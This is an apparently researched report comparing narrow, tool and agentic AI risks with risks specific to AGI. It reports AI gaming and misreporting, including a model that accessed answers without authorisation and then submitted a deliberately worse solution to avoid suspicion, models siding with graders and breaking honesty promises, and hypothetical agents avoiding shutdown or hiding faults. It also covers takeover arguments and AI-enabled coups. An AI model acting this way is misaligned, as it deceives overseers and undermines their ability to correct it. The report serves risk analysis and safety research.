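# How risks from narrow and tool AI compare with risks specific to AGI

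## What are narrow, tool, agentic and general AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) includes both programs that propose new proteins and programs that write software for days without supervision. Some of the dangers researchers attribute to AI would arise only if a system could do nearly anything a person can do and could also act on its own. The standard example is takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power against human wishes. Other dangers may require only a specialised model in the hands of someone who wants to build a weapon. Governments, companies and charities have limited money and attention for AI risk, so they need to know how these two groups of dangers compare. They also need to know whether growing dangers from less general or less autonomous systems could offset some or all of the benefit of making the most general systems safer or postponing them.

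Narrow AI performs well in one domain, such as protein design, and poorly or not at all outside it. Tool AI answers questions or runs computations on request and leaves people to choose and carry out any actions. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself, for example by running code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all human cognitive work about as well as skilled people. In this report, "narrower AI" means any AI short of AGI, whether narrow, tool or agentic.

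These terms describe two different properties of an AI system. "Narrow" and "general" describe how many things the system can do, and "general" also implies a minimum level of skill. "Tool" and "agent" describe whether a person or the system itself acts. Much confusion comes from treating all four terms as stages in a single progression.

### Breadth, autonomy and capability

The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre for the Future of Life Institute, treats AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. According to the summary, existing systems have one or two of these properties. For example, a system can be highly intelligent but narrow, or general but in need of constant human oversight.

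Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate two of these properties, autonomy and generality, on scales from zero to five. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. A level 1 system performs a single automated task while a person directly oversees the rest, a level 4 system handles everything alone in certain circumstances, and a level 5 system operates with no human oversight. Generality runs from mastery of one task, such as a single game, through competence in several unlike domains at level 3, to the entire range of human cognitive tasks at level 5. For capability, meaning how well a system does its tasks, they point to an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which ranks systems against skilled adults. Systems at the 50th percentile count as "competent", those at the 90th as "expert" and those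 at the 99th as "virtuoso".

An AI system can rank higher than another on autonomy but lower on generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a Waymo driverless car at level 4 for autonomy and level 2 for generality, because it drives without a human but does nothing else. They put ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, at level 2 for autonomy and level 3 for generality. A single ranking from "weak AI" to "strong AI" can't show that the car is more autonomous and the chatbot more general.

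Their examples are now old. Extending the same levels to four more useful cases gives roughly this, with the caveat that the placements are judgements and not measurements:

| Example | Breadth | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | 1 to 2: one domain | 1: runs one kind of task on request | Far above human in its domain, nil elsewhere |
| Chatbot that only answers | 3 to 4: most subjects that fit into text | 2: a person starts each exchange and acts on the answer | Expert or better on many questions, uneven |
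| Coding agent of late 2026 | 3 to 4: software first, much else besides | 3 to 4: works alone for long stretches | Above skilled programmers on many tasks, uneven |
| Hypothetical AGI | 4 to 5: nearly all cognitive work | Whatever people allow it, up to 5 | Skilled human level or better throughout |

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists recent achievements of expensive AI runs that illustrate the third row. One run translated a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system most servers run on, and drafted the patches.

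The second and third rows may well describe the same underlying model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes with the tools people attach to it and the setting in which they deploy it, and they add a separate scale for how much a system can affect its surroundings. A financial program that recommends trades and one that executes them can use identical reasoning but differ enormously in the damage they can do. Whether a system is a tool therefore depends on the arrangement between the software and the people using it. People disagree about whether such arrangements will last once removing the human becomes profitable.

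### Where "tool AI" and "AI services" came from

Holden Karnofsky made the first influential case for tool AI in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one; an agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He thought that even an AGI could run this way, as a "tool-AGI", and that this would make it far safer.

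Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which general capability comes from a large and growing set of services for bounded tasks. Some of these services develop new services, and agents are one product among others. Drexler warned that AI services could still empower bad actors and make dangerous AGI agents easier to build.

Karnofsky's and Drexler's proposals both separate breadth of ability from autonomy, and neither is a proposal for narrow AI. Karnofsky's tool could contain knowledge of every subject. Drexler's services could together perform every task without any single system having goals or plans that span all of them.

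### Where AGI begins

There is no agreed standard for how good a system must be to count as AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 as the title for a book whose definition required "autonomous self-control". Later definitions have often dropped that requirement.

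*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one definition of AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts psychologists' tests of people to score AI on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

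Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and judged that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, though a different ten, and compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They describe two profiles that someone might take for AGI, one above the median in all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile in all ten. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes an even more demanding definition, which requires an AGI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. At the lower end, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI.

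So the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about capabilities will not end the dispute, because calling something "intelligent" is partly a value judgment and rival parties use the word to suit their own purposes. That may be too pessimistic about science in general, but it fairly describes the last few years of debate about AGI.

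Changing the definition of AGI can move a risk from one category to the other without changing the risk itself. If a 2026 coding agent crippled a hospital network, the damage could count as an AGI risk by the standard Amodei suggested. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would count as a risk from narrower AI unless the agent had full marks on all ten abilities. A system that was perfect in nine and scored zero on the tenth would get 90% and fall short of AGI, but it is hard to believe that lacking auditory processing, for example, would make it harmless. A definition that ignores autonomy also distorts the comparison, because it counts Karnofsky's tool-AGI as AGI even though tool-AGI lacks autonomy, the feature that most worries people about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when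 AGI will arrive to differing definitions, which also affect estimates of how much risk AGI contributes.

### A test for AGI-specific risk

One way around part of this problem is to define AGI-specific risk as the part of AI risk that would disappear if no system were both general and able to act autonomously. If the chance of some disaster is *p* with AGI, and *q* if nobody ever builds such a system but the rest of AI carries on as it is, the AGI-specific part is *p* − *q*. With invented figures, a disaster that has a 3% chance with AGI and a 2% chance without it contributes one percentage point of AGI-specific risk and two points of other risk. The difference could be negative if AGI would do more to prevent a disaster than to cause it.

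AI takeover is a risk specific to AGI, because to take power despite organised human resistance and keep it, AI systems would have to plan across many domains and act without instruction. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* likewise treats loss of control as a risk that depends on AGI. People might use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other people, but that would be a human seizure of power.

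AGI would make an engineered pandemic more likely, but it isn't necessary for one. Transformer argues that an expert with bad intentions needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities. That could be a biological design tool, a specialised model that predicts or generates proteins, genomes or other biological sequences. An AGI might add uplift, the increase in what a person can do with AI compared with what they can do without it, and people who lack expertise would have the most to gain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional acts by humans who use a capable model, which is consistent with this view. AGI would also make large cyberattacks more likely without being necessary for them. Agents that fall short of AGI can already find hundreds of software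 flaws, and a fully general one could presumably run the whole campaign.

The displacement of people from most economic and political roles is the hardest risk to classify. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence is what would let digital systems replace people wholesale. If Drexler is right, though, a large collection of bounded services could automate nearly as much without a general agent. Whether the risk is specific to AGI then depends on whether such a collection counts as one system. It seems more natural to say that it doesn't, in which case AGI worsens the risk but isn't necessary for it.

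Almost all of the risk of an accident with automated weapons would remain in a world without AGI, because a robotic army only needs to be good at fighting to carry out a mistaken command.

The test sorts dangers by the kind of system they require, not by their cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend) and systemic effects that no one party brings about. Both misalignment and misuse can arise with narrow AI or AGI, though readers often associate misalignment with AGI and misuse with everything else. A narrow game-playing program that exploits a badly written scoring rule is misaligned on a small scale, while a dictator's use of an obedient AGI would be a case of misuse and a risk specific to AGI.

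### An early classification by level of AI

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger (2018), was one of the first attempts to classify these risks. It arranges several dozen scenarios in a grid. The rows are levels of AI power: "narrow AI", which includes robots and drones; "young AI", which surpasses most humans and improves itself but has not yet gained global power; and "mature AI", which has gained it. The columns sort the scenarios by who causes the disaster: people who make mistakes, people who intend harm, people who gamble for profit, the AI itself, several competing agents, or nobody.

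The narrow AI row of Turchin and Denkenberger's table includes accidents in critical infrastructure, AI in dangerous biotechnology, swarms of killer drones and self-improving ransomware. They concluded that different catastrophes dominate at each level of AI, and that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work for narrow AI, where the danger depends mainly on humans. They also gave the absence of AI a separate column, on the grounds that other catastrophic risks would go uncontrolled without it.

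The scheme leaves relative probabilities to later work, so its grid shows that dangers from narrow AI exist but not how large they are. Its rows are also out of date. They are built on the idea that breadth, autonomy and capability rise together, and the agents of late 2026 fit none of them. These agents are far too broad for "narrow AI", they contribute to AI research without improving themselves unaided, and they do not have to fight for survival as the scheme's "young AI" does. On all three scales they sit between a specialised tool and an AGI, closer to AGI on some tasks than on others. Generality and autonomy are therefore matters of degree, and so is the difference between AGI-specific risks and other AI risks. A danger can gradually become more feasible as agents improve, with no date on which it changes category.

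### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Comparisons of AI risk depend on the severity of the outcome as much as on the type of system that causes it. A global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people today. Extinction is the death of everyone. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever remove.

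Authors define "catastrophe" very differently. Chin counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as catastrophic. Grey and Segerie require that about 10% of the world's population be "affected", a much weaker condition than killed, and that recovery remain possible. Turchin and Denkenberger reserve the term for extinction or the end of civilisation. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3% to 6% of those then alive. That is far above Chin's threshold, below 10% if only deaths are counted, and far below Turchin and Denkenberger's threshold. The claim that narrow AI "could cause a catastrophe" may therefore be obvious or extraordinary, depending on the definition used.

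An existential catastrophe also need not be a global catastrophe in the sense of mass death. For example, AI systems could take permanent control and leave everyone alive. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

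## Which dangers arise only with AGI?

Takeover by misaligned AI is the clearest example of a danger that arises only with AGI. The usual argument for taking it seriously has four premises: developers will build general systems that act on their own, some of those systems will acquire aims that nobody intended, people will fail to correct them in time, and the systems will be able to overcome human resistance. Lists of AGI risks often also include AI research done by AI and the seizure of power by a small group of people, but these depend less on AGI than takeover does.

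### The takeover argument step by step

Few people doubt that developers will build such systems if they can. An agent that does a whole job is worth more than a tool that helps someone do it, and developers already train models to carry out long plans. The remaining doubts are that agents might never work well enough, funding might run out, or governments might ban them. This premise is about generality and autonomy. A protein-design model could become a thousand times more accurate without becoming capable of a takeover, because it makes no plans and takes no actions.

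AI systems can develop unintended aims because training rewards behaviour, whatever aim lies behind it. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right instead, which worked equally well when the coin lay in that direction.

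The coin agent was narrow, and its mistake affected only the game. It had no concept of its programmers or of an off switch. In a more general system, an unintended aim can lead to conflict with people. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, and a system that understands the world well enough can work this out. An agent that understood that its programmers could switch it off, and could act over weeks, would have a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its aim.

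The usual objection is that this holds only for unlimited goals, since most people have goals and don't try to conquer the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI takeover, has argued from theorems about rational choice that capable agents will tend to maximise something, because an agent whose preferences don't fit that pattern will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Some philosophers who know these theorems reject their assumptions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has also pointed out that the theorems don't show that a system must have goals about the state of the world. Shah seems right, in which case the premise has to rest on evidence about what training produces.

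People can usually correct a narrow system that goes wrong. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. Such a program can't tell a test from ordinary use, so testing it on X-rays from other hospitals will reveal the fault. A more general system may know that developers test models, what they look for and what they do with models that fail. In one case that Anthropic documented, its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Autonomy also makes correction harder, because an agent that works for days without a person approving each action gives people few chances to stop a bad one.

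Narrow systems fall furthest short on the last premise, that the systems could prevail. The chess program Stockfish beats every human at chess but cannot stop a person from closing the laptop. Opponents in a real conflict can cut the power, freeze bank accounts or change the rules, so a system would need skill in hacking, persuasion, finance and engineering, and the ability to switch between them without instructions. An AGI only about as capable as skilled people might not prevail either. The argument depends on a great many copies working together, or on superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human.

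### Carlsmith's decomposition

The standard form of the argument comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would let them do. He then gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

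| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
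| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two rows cover whether people build the systems, and the third covers unintended aims. The fourth and fifth rows combine the failure to correct the systems with the systems' ability to prevail.

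Carlsmith's description of the dangerous systems doesn't mention AGI, and a system could fit it without being AGI under a strict definition. It could be superhuman at research, strategy and persuasion but mediocre at half of other human work. If such a system took over, the disaster wouldn't count as an AGI-specific risk. The distinction would usually matter little, because any system able to outmanoeuvre human institutions would have most human cognitive skills. Still, leaving out a few abilities wouldn't be enough to exempt a system from Carlsmith's argument.

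### A chain that comes to 2.6%

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the probability far higher in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book whose title is its thesis. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012. One critic of the book replied with a chain of his own. He gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents and a 30% chance that roughly current training methods would leave them catastrophically misaligned. If they would, he gives a 30% chance that better methods also fail. If those fail, he gives a 40% chance that no near miss frightens people into shutting the technology down. Finally, he gives an 80% chance that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone:

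0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

If every factor were 0.9, the product would be 0.59. So even a person who thinks each safeguard has only a one in ten chance of working should give humanity about a 41% chance of avoiding this particular disaster. If every factor were 0.8, the risk would be about 33%. The critic's main argument against near-certainty is that a long chain of likely steps can have an overall probability close to one half.

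The 59% risk is about 23 times the 2.6% risk, mostly because of the two alignment factors. Raising each from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the risk by nine, which alone would take it to 23%. The change in the shutdown factor multiplies the risk by another 2.25, and the change in the ability to prevail by only 1.125. The much-discussed question of whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity therefore accounts for little of the gap between the two sets of numbers.

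A commenter objected that the critic had treated the steps as independent, though mistakes about them would probably be correlated. The critic had said that each number is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, which makes the multiplication valid, but it's hard to estimate such numbers honestly. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment has a 75% chance of being easy, in which case current and better methods each fail 10% of the time, and a 25% chance of being hard, in which case each fails 90% of the time. Current methods then fail with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, as the critic says. Both fail with probability 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21, compared with 0.09 from the critic's figures. If current methods have failed, alignment is probably hard, so better methods fail 70% of the time. This raises the final figure from 2.6% to about 6%.

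Yudkowsky and Soares reject the low factors for more specific reasons. They argue against alignment by default on the grounds that many different sets of drives can produce the same good behaviour in training. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and they say nobody can predict what it would do if it were much more intelligent. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring, yet humans invented contraception. The critic replies that evolution had no plan, whereas developers deliberately train for good behaviour in many settings and can penalise any move towards harming people.

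Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment methods that work on systems weak enough to experiment with may fail on stronger ones, and that engineers may get no second attempt, as with a space probe after launch. Yudkowsky has also argued that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be clever enough to be dangerous. The critic expects help from "oracles", highly capable AIs that answer questions but don't plan, because agents seemed to lag behind chatbots. The agents of late 2026 have weakened this hope that tool AI will arrive in time to make AGI safe.

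Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that warning shots would help. They argue that a disaster clumsy enough to serve as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and that companies might draw the wrong lesson from it. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might call for limits on private development while continuing their own work. In response, the critic cites Chernobyl, after which some countries turned against nuclear power despite its low average risk. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to win by using technology that people wouldn't have thought possible, as guns were to the Aztecs. The critic answers that conquerors also had armies and long programmes of experiments behind them, and that a superintelligence might find it hard to hide experiments on the scale required.

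Neither side has much direct evidence about systems that don't exist yet. But experiments on current models are relevant to the alignment factors, which matter most.

### Experiments on what training selects for

The critic's optimism about current methods rests largely on how well models behave and how harmless their written reasoning looks. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested whether models can behave well for the wrong reasons. They call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that tries to do what developers want.

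To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the same model and gave them opposite beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader favoured one coding style and users favoured the alternative. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used its grader's favoured style in 80% of its programs and the second used that same style in 30%, the 50-point gap would measure how strongly the model sided with the grader against users. They mostly reported the gap on a logarithmic scale of odds, so that shifts in already very common or very rare styles would still register.

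Telling the model directly what the grader wanted would have been easier, but models tended to recognise this as a test. One chose what users preferred because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The documents always gave two parties conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only that the grader liked a style might infer that users liked it too. To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

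They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over other parties rose on average during training, while comparisons that left out the grader changed little. One test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before it saw any documents was already close to 87%, so the main effect was that it became honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a further experiment, gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader far more after it was trained to cheat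 on tests, and the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results support the premise that training produces unintended aims, and they also matter for correcting those aims. If developers penalise a reward-seeker for bad behaviour, it may learn only what graders penalise. When researchers trained models to be truthful, fair and open to correction in realistic situations, scores rose on over 80% of more than 50 alignment benchmarks. This is encouraging, but a reward-seeker that recognised the benchmarks could also score well.

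Reward-seeking is still a long way from takeover. The o3 versions had no safety training, the tasks all involved code, and breaking a promise to finish a program is very different from resisting shutdown. The method also doesn't distinguish between a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants it to protect some other aim. Nor may the effect appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo 3 probably went through much less of this training than o3, so the two results may be compatible, but it's too early to assume that the o3 finding holds for models in general.

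Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why a trait such as reward-seeking spreads during training. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe the pressures on a trait mathematically and test this description on several models and training set-ups. Measuring these pressures would let researchers test explanations they have so far mostly debated in words, including explanations of how misaligned traits become more common.

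*Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, offers one such explanation: more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. If a share *p* of a system's attempts at a task involves reasoning about the grader, and these attempts score *a* on average while the rest score *b*, then *p* changes at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). Both scores improve with practice. On a single task, reasoning about the grader comes to dominate only if it scores higher from the start or improves fast enough to overtake the habits specific to that task. With many tasks, a system can reuse what it learns about graders, while a trick for one task may be useless for the next. Reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough.

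The toy model assumes that reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. Nobody has shown that this is generally true. As a reader of the post noted, arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training should favour honest general skills too. Developers make models general by training them on many kinds of task, so if the prediction holds, generality would help produce unintended aims as well as make them dangerous. A protein-design model that learns only to predict sequences is under no comparable pressure toward such aims.

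### AI research done by AI

Superintelligence matters to the takeover argument, and the most discussed route to it is AI that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the idea a more testable form in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They defined *r* as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles, on a fixed stock of chips, for each doubling of total research effort. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, an *r* of 1.2 means each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, while an *r* of 0.8 means it takes about 19% more. Eth and Davidson found values above 1 plausible. The main counterargument is that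 AI research needs large experiments as well as ideas, and a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments.

Automating AI research doesn't require AGI. A system that could design experiments, write code and interpret results would be enough, even if it couldn't negotiate a contract or teach a class. As of late 2026, AI agents already contribute to AI research, though they don't meet most definitions of AGI.

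Automated research can begin with narrower AI, but most of its danger would come from bringing AGI sooner and with less preparation. If a year of progress took a month, developers would have far less time to find and correct unintended aims in their systems, and a company that paused to check would fall further behind. If nobody ever built AGI, that part of the risk would disappear, but automated research could still speed up progress in specialised models, including biological design tools.

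Research agents that most definitions place below AGI might help train the first AGI. If they were misaligned, they could pass on their own aims or hide faults from the people in charge. A resulting takeover would be specific to AGI, but the best opportunity to prevent it would have come earlier, with the research agents. Making these agents trustworthy is therefore partly work on AGI risk.

### Seizure of power by a small group

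An AI that does what its controllers want could help them seize power. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, collect taxes and keep essential services running, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack.

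Coups happen without AI. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts, about half of them successful. AGI would make the most difference by letting plotters succeed with fewer helpers and hold power for longer. Narrower AI can already reduce the number of helpers, because surveillance software can do some of the work of informers and autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. But a regime that relied on such tools would still depend on engineers, doctors, administrators and farmers, who could strike or desert.

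AGI alone would not be enough for a regime that needs no people, because it could take over the mental work but not the physical work. A ruler with obedient AGI but no robots would still need human soldiers and farm workers. AGI is not strictly necessary either, since Drexler's bounded services and enough robots could in principle replace nearly everyone. But it would probably make such a regime much easier to build, because one general system could run a ministry, a factory and a police force without separate teams to develop and connect the software for each.

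Most of the risk of an ordinary coup would remain without AGI, and narrower AI might well increase it. The risk of a permanent seizure of power, which would be an existential catastrophe, depends much more on AGI. The critic who estimated a 2.6% chance of misaligned takeover also estimated about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The 8% figure doesn't separate coups from engineered pandemics or show how much of the risk would remain without AGI.

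Alignment research can make an AI less likely to take power for itself, but an AI that reliably follows its developers' intentions may also be more useful to a developer who wants to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order, and that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. Both measures can start with the systems that companies and armies already use.

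## Could specialised biology models cause a catastrophe without AGI?

Unlike a takeover, an engineered pandemic requires only people who can design, make and release a pathogen. Specialised biology models could help with the design but can't make or release the pathogen, so the danger depends on who uses them and what those people can already do. A global catastrophe of this kind seems possible without AGI, though most of the evidence concerns smaller epidemics, and more of it concerns chatbots than specialised models.

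### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. Some protein models predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Others propose sequences that should bind to a given target, such as a site on a cancer cell. Genome models learn patterns in DNA much as language models learn patterns in text, and can generate new sequences or estimate the effect of a mutation. Scientists use protein and genome models to develop drugs, vaccines and enzymes. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe such tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*.

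In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. About half design proteins or small molecules. Universities build most of the models, and even the largest training runs take about a hundredth of the computing power used to train leading chatbots. Biology models can therefore escape controls aimed at advanced AI, such as chip export restrictions, as Zakaria pointed out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026). A treaty that prevented AGI by banning very large training runs would barely affect them.

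In 2025, researchers used a genome model to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the viruses they made from these genomes in the laboratory killed *E. coli*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February, calls this the first generative design at the scale of a genome. Designing a pandemic virus would be much harder, because it would have to infect human cells, evade immunity and pass from person to person, and scientists have little data that link genetic sequences to these abilities. Epoch AI thinks that a shortage of data limits progress in biology models more than a shortage of computing power does. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, also identifies data on what sequences do as a bottleneck.

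### More attackers or worse pathogens

According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, could remove informational barriers to an attack, helping more people do what experts can already do. Future biological design tools could help experts create pathogens more harmful than existing ones.

Chatbots could increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack, while design tools could make the worst attacks more severe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people could make a known pathogen, that each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year, and that a tenth of attempts cause an epidemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic is about 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If chatbots increase the number of capable people to 100,000, it rises to 1%. But if no known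 pathogen could kill 10% of humanity, the chance of a global catastrophe from a single attack is still zero. Now suppose that design tools make one in a hundred of these epidemics kill that many people. The yearly chance of a global catastrophe becomes 0.001% with 10,000 capable people and 0.01% with 100,000.

A tenfold increase in attackers matters a great deal for the risk of ordinary epidemics, but the risk of global catastrophe depends more on whether anyone can make a pathogen much worse than natural ones. According to NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks*, a group of experts thought that an AI-designed pathogen could be as damaging as COVID-19 "or potentially much worse". COVID-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million people, or less than half a percent of humanity, so a much worse pandemic could still fall far short of a global catastrophe, and even further short of extinction.

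### From a design to an epidemic

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a diagram of weapon development that marks where chatbots and biological tools could help. In simplified form, and with the main obstacles added, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Help from AI | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chatbots find and explain published information | Few people want to do it; chatbots may refuse |
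| Designing or altering a pathogen | Design tools propose and rank changes; an attacker using a natural pathogen doesn't need them | Scarce data, and many designs that don't work |
| Getting materials | Some advice from chatbots | Controls on pathogens, screening of DNA orders |
| Making and growing the pathogen | Troubleshooting by chatbots, some laboratory automation | Equipment, practical skill and time |
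| Testing | Predictions can reduce the number of experiments | Predictions can't establish how a new pathogen behaves in people |
| Release and spread | Planning advice | Detection, treatment and other public health measures |

An attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so a better design doesn't help someone who can't grow a virus. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed and it turned to a chemical weapon. Design tools are most useful to states and skilled teams that can already handle the other stages.

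Such groups existed long before AI. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons and never caused a pandemic with them, partly because a contagious weapon would also threaten the country that used it. Lack of intent has held these groups back more than lack of ability. The dangerous cases, all possible without AGI, are probably a skilled extremist, a state that miscalculates, or an accident in a weapons programme that design tools had made more ambitious.

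### The tools rated red

In their 2025 Global Risk Index, Toby Webster and colleagues at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find out which existing tools deserve concern. They found 1,131 tools: 890 through a literature search, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. They judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of these to cover eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then gave each of the 57 a composite score for its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

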